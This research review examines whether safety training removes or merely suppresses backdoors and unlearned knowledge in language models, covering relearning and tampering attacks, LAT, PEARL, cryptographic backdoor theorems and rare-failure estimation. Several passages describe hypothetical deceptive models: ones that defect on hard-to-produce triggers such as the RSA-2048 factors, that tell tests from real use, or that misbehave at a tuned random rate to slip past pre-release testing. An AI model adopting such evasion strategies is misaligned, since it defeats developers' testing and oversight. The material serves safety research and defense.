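When a model passes every test of its outputs, the parts of the network that produced the bad behavior may be gone, or they may be intact but inactive on the test inputs. If they are intact, they could become active again on an untested input or after further training for an unrelated purpose.

Researchers have three main ways to tell whether a behavior has been removed or only suppressed. They can retrain the model briefly and see how fast the behavior returns, disturb the model's weights or activations, or examine its internal representations.

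### Two networks with the same clean result

In the gated network, one step of adversarial training shut the gate to the trigger (b = 11.5) but left most of the payload in place (v = 4.5). For comparison, a second network has a gate that still opens for the trigger (b = 9) but no payload (v = 0). The table gives each network's harmful output in four tests. The retraining uses the trigger as input, a harmful output of 5 as the target and a learning rate of 0.1.

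| Test | Payload hidden | Payload removed |
|---|---|---|
| Present the trigger | 0 | 0 |
| Set b to 9, then present the trigger | 4.5 | 0 |
| Add 0.4 to the gate's output, without the trigger | 1.8 | 0 |
| Retrain for five steps, then present the trigger | 0 | 4.7 |

Changing b or disturbing the gate's output exposes the hidden payload. Retraining would lead researchers to conclude, wrongly, that the payload had been removed. It doesn't return, because the shut gate leaves no gradient to follow, while the network without a payload learns a new one in five steps. Large networks seldom shut off a behavior this completely, and hidden behaviors usually do return quickly. But a quick return is weak evidence of suppression unless researchers also know how fast a network that never had the behavior would learn it.

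Samanta, Singh and Chaudhuri (2026), in *Hidden, Not Deleted*, found a hidden signal of this kind in a small trained network. The network compresses 16 features into four numbers and then reconstructs them. The researchers trained it to stop outputting one feature, and measured how often its output was higher for an input with the feature than for one without it. Training lowered this figure from 85% to 50%, the level expected from guessing. Restoring a single bias, the counterpart of b, raised it to 82%.

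When Samanta and colleagues instead removed the minus sign from the network's hidden score, the output rose more for inputs that lacked the feature, so a larger output alone would not have shown that the signal had survived. Restoring the bias no longer helped when training could also change the layer that encodes the features, although flexible predictors could still find traces of the feature.

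### Relearning from two examples

Sheshadri and colleagues tested whether LAT makes models unlearn knowledge more thoroughly than other training does. They used WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions that serve as a proxy for dangerous knowledge of biology and cybersecurity. Random guessing would score about 25%.

Sheshadri and colleagues applied two unlearning methods to Zephyr 7B, an open chatbot. Gradient ascent makes the text to be forgotten less probable, while RMU pushes the model's activations on that text toward a random direction. In the LAT versions, an adversary disturbed the activations to help the model predict the text, and the model was trained to forget it despite the disturbance. They then retrained each model up to 20 times on the same two passages from the forgotten material. The table gives the best scores after this retraining, in percent.

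| Model | Biology | Cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|
| Original, before unlearning | 62.5 | 43.2 |
| Gradient ascent | 63.0 | 42.2 |
| Gradient ascent with LAT | 55.4 | 40.0 |
| RMU | 50.3 | 35.0 |
| RMU with LAT | 43.0 | 31.0 |

On average, retraining closed 74.7% of the gap between the unlearned and original models without latent adversarial training (LAT), and 59.9% with it. Gradient ascent alone lowered the biology score to 37.4%, and retraining on two passages fully restored it. With LAT, the score fell to 26.9%, and retraining recovered about 80% of the loss. Two passages can't contain the answers to most of the test, so much of the knowledge must still have been in the weights.

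LAT therefore made the knowledge harder to recover but left a lot of it in place. The size of the advantage is uncertain because each method had only three runs. For RMU in biology, the results varied so much between runs that LAT's seven-point lead could be chance. Sheshadri and colleagues write that their results "support but do not yet confirm" the hypothesis that LAT can remove the circuitry behind bad behavior.

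They also made Llama 2 unlearn the Harry Potter books, then tried to recover the knowledge with prompts instead of retraining. When the prompt included a summary of the books, the model's familiarity score was 57.5% before unlearning, 11.6% after unlearning without LAT, and 3.9% after unlearning with it. This is a good result against prompts, but the WMDP models had also scored low before they were retrained.

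### Has the model remembered, or learned again?

Retraining a model on material it has unlearned can teach it that material again, which would make a successful removal look like a failure. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, avoided this by using facts that can't be guessed from one another, such as the years of unrelated events. They made a model unlearn all the facts, retrained it on four fifths of them, and tested it on the rest. If accuracy rises on the facts left out of retraining, the model must have kept them.

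For knowledge from pretraining, models treated with any of the three unlearning methods compared, including RMU, could be retrained to at least 88% of the accuracy that the original model reached after the same retraining. Similarly, *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?* (Doshi and Stickland, 2024) found that training on unrelated data alone almost completely restored what two unlearning methods had suppressed.

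Knowledge a model had learned more recently was easier to remove. Deeb and Roger fine-tuned a model on the birth years of made-up people and then had it unlearn them. The recovery rate was below 35% for two of the three unlearning methods. They suspect that fine-tuning makes shallow changes that are easy to reverse, though they tried only one dataset of this kind. Researchers usually plant backdoors in model organisms by brief fine-tuning, so if Deeb and Roger are right, tests on these models overestimate how well a method would remove a fault that formed during pretraining.

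Even planted backdoors often survive attempts to remove them. In *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense*, Min, Qin and colleagues (2024) retrained image classifiers that several defenses had apparently cleaned. They used five passes through 1,000 images, a few of which contained the trigger. For two of the best defenses, the backdoor's attack success rate rose back to about 82% and 85% on average. Classifiers that had never had a backdoor stayed safe under the same retraining, so the images alone can't explain the backdoor's return. Classifiers that had trained on the real trigger with correct labels also stayed safe.

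Min and colleagues also revived the backdoor without changing the cleaned classifiers' weights. They trained a small network to alter each picture slightly, in a way that imitated the effect of retraining. A leftover mechanism can therefore be dangerous even when outsiders can only send inputs.

Training a model to copy the outputs of one that never learned a capability does not remove the capability either. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) trained one small language model on English and Korean and another on English alone. They then trained the bilingual model to match the English-only model's outputs in both languages until the two behaved almost identically. When they retrained both on Korean, the formerly bilingual model learned it much faster. A randomly initialized model trained to copy the same outputs learned Korean about as slowly as the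 English-only model did.

Lee and colleagues found that after ordinary unlearning, training a new network to copy the model (distillation) made the lost skill much slower to return. This takes a lot of computation, so they also tried damaging the old weights with random noise and repairing the model by distillation. At its strongest setting, this was as robust as retraining from scratch on filtered data and used 60% to 80% of the computation. Distillation might also remove a dormant backdoor, since a new network that never sees the trigger has no example of the payload to copy, but the experiments covered languages, arithmetic and dangerous knowledge, not backdoors.

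### Tampering with weights and activations

In *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) used eight methods to make Llama 3 8B unlearn dangerous biology. They then tried to recover the knowledge with five attacks on the prompt and six on the model itself. The attacks on the model disturbed its embeddings or later activations, deleted some of its weights, or retrained it for at most 16 steps.

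Every method that kept the model useful failed to withstand retraining. For six of the eight methods, a single training step on 64 examples raised the biology score by more than 25 percentage points. The one method that withstood retraining also impaired the model's ability to write fluently.

LAT did not help in this comparison. The table gives biology scores in percent for the version of each model that best combined unlearning with general ability.

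| Model | No attack | Best attack on the prompt | Best attack on the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 70 | 75 | 71 |
| RMU | 26 | 34 | 57 |
| RMU with LAT | 32 | 39 | 64 |

Tampering closed about 70% of the gap to the original model's score for RMU and 84% for RMU with LAT. Sheshadri and colleagues found the reverse. This test used a different base model and allowed the attacker up to 128 examples instead of two, so LAT may slow down a very weak attack without stopping a stronger one. The table includes only one version of each model, so the difference could also come from the details of training.

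Retraining an unlearned model can also give a developer a cautious estimate of what an unknown prompt might bring out. Che and colleagues found that in 64 of 65 unlearned models, the better of two retraining attacks recovered at least as much knowledge as the best prompt attack. On 60 models, retraining also did at least as well as further prompt attacks from the UK AI Security Institute, which had kept them secret from the people building the defenses. However, Che and colleagues knew which knowledge they were looking for. A developer worried about an unknown payload wouldn't know what to retrain the model on or what to measure afterward.

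They also tampered with models that developers had trained to resist jailbreaks, including Sheshadri and colleagues' LAT version of Llama 3, and found all of them vulnerable. *TamperBench* (2026) has since gathered many such attacks and defenses into one toolkit, which should make it easier to compare results between papers.

### Training from half-finished bad answers

If suppressed behavior tends to return, developers could try to make the suppression last. *Suppressing Misaligned Behaviors in Language Models, Durably* (He, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for this called PEARL (Prefix-Expanded Adversarial Reinforcement Learning). Once a model has mostly stopped misbehaving, ordinary reinforcement learning gives it almost no practice recovering from a bad start to an answer.

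PEARL creates that practice as follows:

1. Sample answers from the misbehaving model and store those that a judge, usually another language model, marks as bad.
2. Optionally, train the model briefly on good answers.
3. For each prompt, prepare several starting points. One is the prompt alone. The others add the opening of a stored bad answer, cut off at a random place.
4. Have the model write several continuations from each starting point, and reward the good ones.
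5. Update the weights to make the better continuations more likely. The borrowed opening does not count toward the reward or the update.

The last step compares each continuation only with others from the same starting point:

advantage = (r − μ) / σ

Here r is the continuation's reward, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards in its group. Suppose the model starts from a bad opening, and one of four continuations recovers and gets a reward of 1, while the other three get −1. The mean is −0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.87, so the recovery has an advantage of 1.73 and each failure has −0.58, which means training strongly favors the recovery. If all four continuations from the plain prompt are good, their rewards are equal and the model learns nothing from the group.

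Like LAT, PEARL puts the model into a bad state and trains it to behave well from there. But PEARL does this with text that a model wrote, whereas LAT's perturbations may create states that no text could produce.

He et al. tested PEARL on two faults in GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI. They trained one copy to follow hints in exam questions, such as a claim that a senior researcher had chosen a certain wrong answer. Hints made the original model switch from the right answer to the wrong one 26.1% of the time, and this rose to 70.3% after the training. They trained another copy on insecure code, which made 29.5% of its answers to unrelated questions misaligned. The table gives the rates of bad behavior after suppression, in percent, and how they changed with further training.

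| Fault and further training | Supervised training | Ordinary reinforcement learning | PEARL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hints, no further training | 5.9 | 6.6 | 2.0 |
| Hints, 500 examples of following them | 7.5 | 9.4 | 5.8 |
| Hints, 2,000 examples of following them | 35.5 | 36.3 | 21.8 |
| Hints, 6,000 unrelated reasoning examples | 11.1 | 12.4 | 4.1 |
| Insecure code, no further training | 3.8 | 3.2 | 1.0 |
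| Insecure code, 18,000 more examples of it | 14.8 | 6.3 | 1.7 |

PEARL did best in every row, and its advantage was clearest for the fault from insecure code. The same language model judged the answers in both training and these tests, which could have inflated the results, but three other judges also rated PEARL the most durable. The gap was smaller, but still present, when ordinary reinforcement learning was given as many continuations per prompt as PEARL.

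The effect of supervised training lasted better than that of PEARL in one setting. On Qwen3-4B, a smaller model, supervised training left the rate of following hints at 3.9%, compared with 1.6% for PEARL. Both rates rose to about 7.5% after training on 500 examples of following hints, but after 2,000 the supervised model's rate was lower. He et al. attribute this to the supervised training data, which paired the same hints that caused the fault with correct reasoning. A more elaborate method may add little when developers can train directly against a narrow fault.

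These results are some evidence that the mechanism did not stay fully intact. In GPT-OSS-20B, training on 2,000 examples had originally produced the hint-following fault at a rate of 70.3%. After the fault was suppressed, a similar number of examples brought the rate back to only 35.5% in the model suppressed with supervised training and 21.8% in the one suppressed with PEARL. The comparison is rough because the two rounds of training may have used different settings. The suppression could also have taught the models to resist hints actively while leaving the old mechanism in place.

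In all these experiments, the developers already knew what the bad behavior was. PEARL needs bad answers to truncate and a judge that can recognize them. If a model misbehaves only under an unknown trigger, ordinary prompts will produce no bad answers to store, and PEARL becomes ordinary reinforcement learning.

### What changes inside the model?

Researchers can sometimes check whether the parts of a model that produce a behavior are still there after training. Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, found sets of weights in GPT-2 that promote toxic words when active. Preference training with DPO cut the model's toxicity score from 0.453 to 0.208 but left those weights almost unchanged. Small changes elsewhere had shifted the activations so that the toxic weights were active less often, which is close to raising b and leaving v alone. The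 researchers could make the model toxic again by reactivating those weights.

In *Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal*, Abbas, Petrova and colleagues (2025) subtracted Llama 2 7B's activations on harmless requests from its activations on harmful ones. Two directions accounted for about 74% of the variation in these differences after LAT, compared with about 54% in the original model and 49% after adversarial training on the embeddings. LAT concentrated refusal in fewer directions, although the researchers had expected it to spread refusal over more.

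Abbas and colleagues removed each model's main refusal direction from its activations while it responded to harmful requests. The LAT model refused 16.9% of the requests, the original model 20.4%, and the model with embedding training 38.1%. The difference between the LAT and original models is small enough to be chance, but LAT clearly did worse than embedding training. However, the LAT model held up better when the researchers removed a direction calculated from another model. LAT had made refusal stronger and more distinct, which also made it easier for someone with access to the model to find and remove.

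In this model, LAT seems to have changed the tendency to refuse harmful requests more than the ability to answer them. The adversary was untargeted and acted at one early layer, so targeted LAT might have a different effect. Nobody has done the same analysis on a backdoor that LAT appeared to remove, which would test more directly whether the payload is gone.

Internal measurements can also mislead. *Sparse-Autoencoder-Guided Internal Representation Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2025) examined models that had unlearned particular people or things by gradient ascent. Features that signal a familiar name had weakened, but features that signal an unfamiliar one had not strengthened, so the models probably still recognized the names. Recognition alone doesn't mean the unwanted behavior is still there, and neither do the traces of the trigger in Huang and colleagues' decontaminated agent.

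Knowledge can also remain in a model when a search of its internals fails to find it. Deeb and Roger point out that simple classifiers applied to the activations of RMU models fail to find the supposedly removed knowledge, yet jailbreaks can still bring it out. Activations show only what the model computes on a given prompt, and the weights may hold much more.

A model with simpler activations doesn't necessarily use fewer connections to produce a behavior. In *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way* (2026), an adversarially trained model used 26% fewer internal features than an ordinary one, but reproducing 85% of a behavior took the same number of connections in both, about 1,000. The adversarially trained model needed fewer connections only for reproducing 90% or more of the behavior, and it needed more for reproducing 70%.

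### What does slow relearning show?

Slow relearning shows that a particular kind of retraining doesn't quickly restore the behavior, but other kinds might. Deeb and Roger tested a method designed to make harmful fine-tuning difficult and recovered the knowledge anyway by trying many learning rates. Developers can also train directly for slow relearning, as *Efficient Unlearning through Maximizing Relearning Convergence Delay* (2026) does. Slow relearning is then weaker evidence that the original mechanism is gone.

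Fast relearning doesn't prove that the old mechanism survived, because a behavior can return through a new one. *BLOCK-EM* (2026) describes a way to prevent emergent misalignment by penalizing changes to the internal features that usually carry it. This worked at first, but misalignment gradually returned with longer training, apparently through other features. How quickly behavior changes can also depend on incidental properties of the data, such as answer length. In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), a few good examples seemed to correct misaligned models almost at once, but most of this effect disappeared when the good and bad answers had similar lengths.

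Removal is also a matter of degree. *Understanding Machine Unlearning Through the Lens of Mode Connectivity* (2026) reports that as the weights move in a straight line from an original model to its unlearned version, the model first stops repeating the text it was trained to forget word for word, and only later loses the underlying knowledge. Stronger training may therefore turn suppression into removal, and a relearning test shows roughly how far that change has gone.

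None of these tests measures a model's motives. Retraining measures how easily a developer or attacker can make a model behave badly, and a model with good motives could give the same result as one that is only pretending to have them. Che and colleagues recount that earlier researchers undid GPT-3.5's safety training with as few as ten examples. The model already had the skills to answer harmful requests and needed only a little training to use them, so the result doesn't show that it had been waiting for a chance to misbehave. A model could also be slow to relearn one bad behavior and still have an unwanted goal that it would pursue in some other way.

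## Can any training procedure cover rare triggers?

The coverage objection holds that training cannot correct behavior under triggers that nobody can find or produce. Relearning tests measure how far training has removed a known behavior, but they can't be run on a behavior nobody has seen. The objection starts from the arithmetic of rare events, and it is harder to answer when a trigger is difficult to produce or when someone has used cryptography to hide it.

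### How much do clean tests prove?

Suppose a developer tests a model n times, sees no failures, and then releases it for m uses. Suppose also that every test and every use fails independently with the same unknown probability q, and that before testing, the developer considers every value of q from 0 to 1 equally likely (a uniform prior).

Under this prior, the chance of k clean results in a row is 1/(k + 1). Dividing the chance of n + m clean results by the chance of n gives (n + 1)/(n + m + 1), the chance that m clean uses follow n clean tests. The chance of at least one failure in use is therefore

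m / (n + m + 1)

Hubinger analyzed this model in *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment*. After ten million clean tests, the chance of at least one failure in a billion uses is about 99%. After a billion clean tests it is 50%, and lowering it to 1% takes 99 billion clean tests. To make a failure unlikely, tests have to far outnumber uses, which is unrealistic for a popular chatbot.

The 99% depends heavily on the prior, so it is not a forecast. A uniform prior gives no weight to the possibility that the model never fails. If the developer starts with even odds that it never fails and spreads the other half uniformly, ten million clean tests lower the chance of a failure in a billion uses to about one in ten million. But that prior is too generous, since very low nonzero failure rates are almost impossible under it from the start. If the developer instead starts with a 10% chance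 of a backdoor that activates once in 100 million uses, ten million clean tests lower that chance only to about 9%, because they would miss the backdoor 90% of the time. If the backdoor is there, a billion uses will almost certainly activate it. In general, n clean tests are good evidence against failure rates well above 1/n but very weak evidence against rates far below it.

A developer may tolerate an isolated failure. Under the uniform prior, with n tests and m uses, the chance of at least k failures is roughly [m/(n + m)]ᵏ. With a billion tests and 100 million uses, this is 9% for one failure and 0.8% for two. If only two failures in a row would be a disaster, the chance is about 0.002% even with ten million tests and a billion uses. Hubinger thought cases like these might make a useful guarantee possible. However, the calculation treats failures as independent, and a trigger can make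 them cluster. If the trigger is a date, every use after that date may fail.

The arithmetic also holds only if testing and use look alike. If the trigger occurs only in use, the failure rate in testing is zero however many tests the developer runs. Hubinger doubted that developers could rule this out, because the two settings would have to be indistinguishable. Release tests all happen before use, so a date alone could distinguish the two.

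A model that misbehaves at random could get past the tests even if it couldn't tell them from real use. Hubinger considered a model whose goal is to misbehave at least once after release without being caught before it. With ten million tests and a billion uses, its best rate is about once in 217 million. The tests would catch it only 4.5% of the time, and if it passed, it would have a 99% chance of misbehaving at least once in use. This would take very fine control over its own behavior, but a search over inputs would not find a trigger, because no particular input would cause the misbehavior.

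### Triggers that are easier to check than to produce

Hubinger credits Christiano with the example of a model that defects, or acts against its developers, only when its input contains the two large prime factors of RSA-2048. RSA-2048 is a 617-digit number from a public code-breaking challenge, and nobody had found its factors when Hubinger wrote in 2019.

The model can check any proposed pair of factors by multiplying them, but finding the pair is much harder. For example, one multiplication confirms that 89 × 97 = 8,633, but someone who has only 8,633 must try one divisor after another. To produce the trigger, a red team would have to find factors that professional mathematicians had failed to find. The model could still encounter the trigger later, once somebody published the answer.

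Hubinger's point applies beyond this puzzle, since a model can use as its trigger any condition that is easier to check than to satisfy. For example, a tester can type a future date into a prompt, but can't supply the real news, prices and web pages from that date. A model that checks several of these would be hard to fool. Safety training worked fairly well against the future-headline backdoors that Price and colleagues planted, but it might do worse against a model that ran a precise check.

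A trigger that requires a counterexample to an unproved conjecture is harder still, because a red team can't be sure that such an input exists. With RSA-2048, the team at least knows that an input containing the factors exists, because the number is known not to be prime.

In Hubinger's relaxed adversarial training, which was designed for such cases, an overseer judges how the model would behave on an input that nobody can write. The overseer can't run the model on the factors of RSA-2048, but it can ignore any condition that the model can't test, because such conditions have no effect on the model's behavior. If the overseer is the same model with extra help, it should also have all the information that the model has about possible conditions. This makes the list of conditions much shorter, but the overseer still has to work out which ones matter.

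### What do the theorems on hidden backdoors prove?

An attacker can make a trigger hard to find. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) studied a customer who pays a dishonest company to train a classifier. The classifier works well but contains a backdoor, and the company keeps a secret key. With the key, the company can change any input very slightly and get the label it wants. If the customer is a bank, the company could charge loan applicants to tell them a small change to the requested amount that guarantees approval.

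Their first theorem applies to any classifier. It assumes that secure digital signatures exist, and that the customer can run the classifier but not look inside it. No efficient procedure can then find even one input on which the backdoored classifier differs from the original. A procedure is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. Adversarial training that only queries the classifier would therefore find no backdoored input to train on. Even someone who had seen several of the company's altered inputs couldn't produce a new one.

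The second theorem applies even when the customer can inspect the weights and the training data. It shows that if certain well-studied mathematical problems are hard, no efficient procedure can distinguish the backdoored classifier from one trained honestly. However, it covers only two simple kinds of model, and the company must control the random numbers used in training. The theorem leaves open whether the same is possible for other popular training methods.

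Goldwasser and colleagues also proved that backdoors of the first kind can survive further gradient descent, but did not settle whether the second kind can. A defender may still be able to disable a backdoor without detecting it. Adding random noise to each input can do this if the defender knows roughly how large the company's changes to the input are, but a company that expects the noise can plan around it.

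Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, gave the defender an easier job, which is to recognize the trigger when it arrives. They describe a game:

1. The attacker chooses a clean classifier f and a distribution of inputs.
2. A random draw from that distribution picks the trigger.
3. The attacker builds a second classifier, f*, which gives a different answer from f on the trigger but disagrees with f on at most a fraction ε of inputs.
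4. The defender receives either f with a random input or f* with the trigger, and must say which.

If computation is unlimited, the defender almost always wins when ε is far below 1/d, where d is the VC dimension, the largest number of inputs that the available classifiers can label in every possible combination. For d = 1,000, the backdoor must affect far fewer than one input in a thousand. The defender trains new classifiers on small samples of the suspect classifier's answers and has them vote on the input. Since f* rarely disagrees with f, most samples contain no corrupted answers, and the vote usually gives the clean label. A rarer trigger is therefore easier to recognize in this game, although it is harder to find in advance.

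With realistic limits on computation, whether a defense exists depends on the kind of classifier. If an efficient algorithm can learn that kind from examples, an efficient defense exists. But for the class of all circuits of reasonable size, no efficient defense does meaningfully better than guessing. This negative result relies on standard cryptographic assumptions and on indistinguishability obfuscation, a strong method of scrambling programs. It is a worst-case result, so it doesn't imply that networks produced by ordinary training are equally hard to defend.

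Christiano and colleagues also found a case where a defense that looks at the mechanism needs very little computation. A decision tree runs its input through a series of yes-or-no questions and gives the answer at the end of the path, called a leaf. If the inputs are random bits, a leaf 20 questions deep receives about one input in a million. To change its answer on so few inputs, a tree needs a path about that long. In a tree with 1,000 leaves, an ordinary input has at most a 0.1% chance of ending up that deep, so the defender can flag any input that does. Nobody has a comparable test for large neural networks.

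### LAT looks for the switch instead of the trigger

Latent adversarial training is the most direct reply to the RSA-2048 example, because its adversary needs only the internal switch and not the factors.

The theorems on hidden backdoors do not entirely rule this out. The first covers defenders who can only query the classifier, while LAT works on its internals. The second is more of a problem because it rules out any efficient way to tell the backdoored classifier from the honest one. LAT would provide one if its adversary reliably found failures in the backdoored classifier and none in the honest one. LAT could still disable the backdoor by making the classifier more robust in general, but the developer would never learn whether there had been one.

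In an ordinary trained network, a switch can lie beyond the perturbation bound, as in the earlier gate example. Spreading the switch over many units can make it easier or harder to reach. Suppose a payload appears when 100 activations add up to 10. Raising each by 0.1 takes a disturbance of length 1, whereas raising a single activation by 10 takes length 10. But if the payload appears only when all 100 have risen by 1, the disturbance must have length 10, and an adversary with a bound of 6 can raise only 36 of them by that much. If the output doesn't change until the last one has risen, the adversary also can't use the gradient to find the disturbance.

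One suggestion in the discussion of *Latent Adversarial Training* was to base the bound on the network's weights, which limit how large any activation can become. With N units in each layer, d layers, and weights and inputs of about 1, the limit is roughly Nᵈ. For 100 units and four layers, that is 100 million, which barely restricts the activations. Accounting for how much each layer stretches its input would give a tighter limit. Even so, a bound large enough to reach every possible switch may be too large for useful training.

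Another comment pointed out that LAT relies on deception developing gradually, so that small disturbances can expose it early. A more capable model might become deceptive suddenly. Strengthening the adversary as the model improves could remedy this, and might also help with scrambled internals.

### Does harmful behavior have to use circuits that training exercises?

Christiano gave a different reply in 2018, based on the payload. He argued that causing serious harm on purpose takes skill, and that gradient descent builds skill only in the parts of a network that do something during training. A capable payload must therefore use circuits that also run on training inputs, where they happen to behave well. The network can still be competent on unfamiliar inputs, as long as that competence came from training.

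The network must also check for the trigger during training. In the gated network, the detector runs on every ordinary input and returns 0. If a model's trigger is the factors of RSA-2048, the model has to test each training input for them somehow. A developer might therefore be able to find the check by studying how the network processes ordinary inputs, without producing the trigger.

This argument supports inspecting networks more than training them, since training tends to preserve shared circuits and may never correct the check. Christiano illustrated the value of inspection by imagining aliens who breed humans to solve math problems. The humans seem dependable if the aliens look only at their answers, but if the aliens could read the humans' thoughts, they might learn that the humans cooperate only because they expect to die otherwise.

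The argument is weaker for simple payloads, such as deleting a directory, which takes a single command and little skill. It is also weaker for models that reason at length before acting, because they might combine ordinary skills into a new plan after release. In that case, there might be no stored check for developers to find in training.

Repeatedly training away the failures that people can recognize inside a network may leave only the ones they can't recognize. Christiano therefore thought that a developer who was unsure of the inspection tools and found one potentially catastrophic failure should treat it as a near miss and seriously rework the project.

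Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, questioned whether any of this could provide a guarantee. Adversarial training has to find every way a model could fail catastrophically, because the model could still cause a catastrophe if it encountered one that training missed. Shah thought that an adversary with enough information might find every such failure, but that nobody would have a strong argument that it had. Christiano had acknowledged a similar problem. If finding the Nth failure takes 2ᴺ seconds, a year of searching would find the first 23 failures, and a thousand years would find only ten more.

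Verification would avoid the search for triggers by proving that no input leads to bad behavior. Shah objected mainly that nobody can define bad behavior precisely enough for a proof. Shah also expected a proof to require far more checks than training does, especially in a complicated environment. Christiano replied that a proof might not need so many checks if the property is easy to satisfy, such as one that any network could satisfy after a small change. They disagree partly about whether success requires a guarantee. Shah's objections are strong against a guarantee, but methods that can't provide one may still remove many failures.

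### Estimating how often a model fails

Developers may be able to estimate the chance of a failure even when they can't find an example of it. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) makes this argument using SHA-256, a standard cryptographic function that turns any input into a random-looking string of 256 bits. Finding an input that produces a particular string is practically impossible, but the chance that a random input produces it is easy to estimate at 1 in 2²⁵⁶.

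They tested the idea on language models with one, two or four layers. The inputs were random strings of tokens from eight distributions, such as English words or computer code. The rare event was the model predicting a particular next token. They ran each model on about 4.3 billion inputs to get the true probabilities, which ranged from one in 100,000 to one in a billion. Each estimation method could run the model only 65,536 times, so plain sampling would usually have found no examples.

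Importance sampling draws inputs from a distribution in which a rare event is more common, then corrects for the change. Suppose the event normally happens once in a million inputs but once in a hundred under the new distribution, and each input that causes it is 10,000 times as common there as normal. In 65,536 draws, the event happens about 655 times. Counting each case as 1/10,000 of an event and dividing by the number of draws gives the correct estimate of one in a million.

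Activation extrapolation can estimate the probability of an event that never occurs in the sample. In the better of their two versions, Wu and Hilton split the model's final activations into two uncorrelated parts, then combine each part from one input with the other part from every other input. Suppose the event requires an unusual value in both parts, and each unusual value occurs once in 10,000 inputs. Among 65,536 inputs, about 6.6 have each unusual value, but probably none has both. Recombining the parts gives 4.3 billion pairs, of which about 43 have both, so the estimate is one in 100 million. This estimate is correct only if the two parts are independent.

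Importance sampling gave the most accurate estimates, followed by the recombination method. A simpler form of extrapolation was barely better than guessing the same value every time. But importance sampling has to find inputs that cause the event, so it fails on the same hidden triggers as red teaming. Training a model to lower an estimate from importance sampling is essentially adversarial training. Training it to lower an estimate from extrapolation would be a new method and could in principle work against triggers that nobody can produce.

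Wu and Hilton suggest applying such a method to a distribution wide enough to include every situation the model might meet, and asking whether the model would ever do something catastrophic. Their experiments were much simpler, with tiny models, inputs made of independent tokens, and a single output token as the event. A deliberately chosen trigger could also be far rarer than anything they measured. For example, the chance that a random 1,024-bit number is one of the factors of RSA-2048 is around 10⁻³⁰⁸. To distinguish that from zero, an estimator would have to represent the check itself, because even small statistical errors would be far larger than the probability.

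In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) studied a more practical question using full-sized Claude models. A developer has tried a few hundred or thousand prompts and wants to know how bad the worst prompt will be among many more. For each prompt, the researchers measure the elicitation probability p, the chance that the model's answer shows the bad behavior. A prompt that the model refuses 999 times in 1,000 would probably pass a single test, but its p of 0.1% shows that it isn't safe.

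They found that the highest values of p tend to grow as the number of prompts increases. With each tenfold increase, −ln p for the worst prompt shrinks by a roughly constant factor. In the example below, the developer has measured the first two rows and forecasts the others with a factor of 0.75.

| Number of prompts | −ln p for the worst prompt | p for the worst prompt |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 9.21 | 0.01% |
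| 1,000 | 6.91 | 0.1% |
| 10,000 | 5.18 | 0.56% |
| 100,000 | 3.89 | 2.1% |

Jones and colleagues' main experiments used requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. The researchers used up to 1,000 prompts to forecast the worst result from as many as 90,000. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the truth 72% of the time, but some forecasts were so poor that the average error was a factor of about 50. A forecast that is too low gives developers false confidence. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler statistical method.

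They also forecast how often different system prompts would lead a model to choose power-seeking or self-preserving answers to multiple-choice questions. Their forecasts of the highest probability were off by 0.05 on average. But a model's choices on such questions may differ from what it does when it can act freely.

Many small risks can also add up. If a million prompts each have a one-in-a-million chance of a harmful answer, the chance of at least one harmful answer is 63%. Jones and colleagues could forecast this combined risk too, but not accurately enough for a guarantee.

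Their method assumes that the prompts in testing and in use come from the same distribution, and they tested it on at most about a thousand times as many prompts as it had been given. It also assumes a smooth trend among the worst prompts, which is reasonable for jailbreaks because an attempt that fails often still had a small chance of working. A backdoor with a sharp trigger breaks the trend, because p can stay near zero on every prompt without the trigger and jump to nearly 1 on a prompt with it.

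### What does current evidence rule out?

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) assesses the company's own models and treats misalignment that pervades a model's behavior separately from misalignment that depends on context. It concludes that severe, pervasive misalignment is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed. It argues only that the expected harm from context-dependent misalignment is low and that safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe. The report lists as a limitation that some forms of context-dependent misalignment may be harder to find and more harmful than the company expects.

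METR, a group that evaluates AI systems, reviewed this part of the case in October 2026. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes's best guess was that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment was indeed low as of July 2026. They based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, and much less on alignment training or safeguards. But they called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version, they also thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

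The review was fairly brief and relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have blocked or redacted the review but did neither, and Jurkovic and colleagues did not change their conclusions in response to its comments. Their judgment supports a limited form of the coverage objection, which is that current tests can't confidently exclude hidden misalignment, even at a company with full access to its own models. Reassurance based on models' limited capabilities will also weaken as models improve.

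### Does it matter where the trigger came from?

The coverage objection is close to decisive when an attacker controls the whole training process or can edit the weights, which is the situation the theorems describe. Someone who receives a model from an untrusted supplier can't count on any search to find a well-hidden backdoor. The better protection is to control how the model is made. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest having the supplier prove that it followed the agreed procedure, using random numbers it did not choose. But such proofs take much more computation than the training itself, and they don't help a customer who relies on the supplier to design the training.

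Many attackers can do less than this and may only be able to slip bad examples into the training data. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) proves that they can't gain the same protection if all the information about the trigger reaches the model through the labels on those examples. The model then has to learn the trigger from the examples, and a defender with as many labeled examples could learn it by running the same training. An attacker therefore can't use this method to plant a trigger that is too hard for such a defender to learn.

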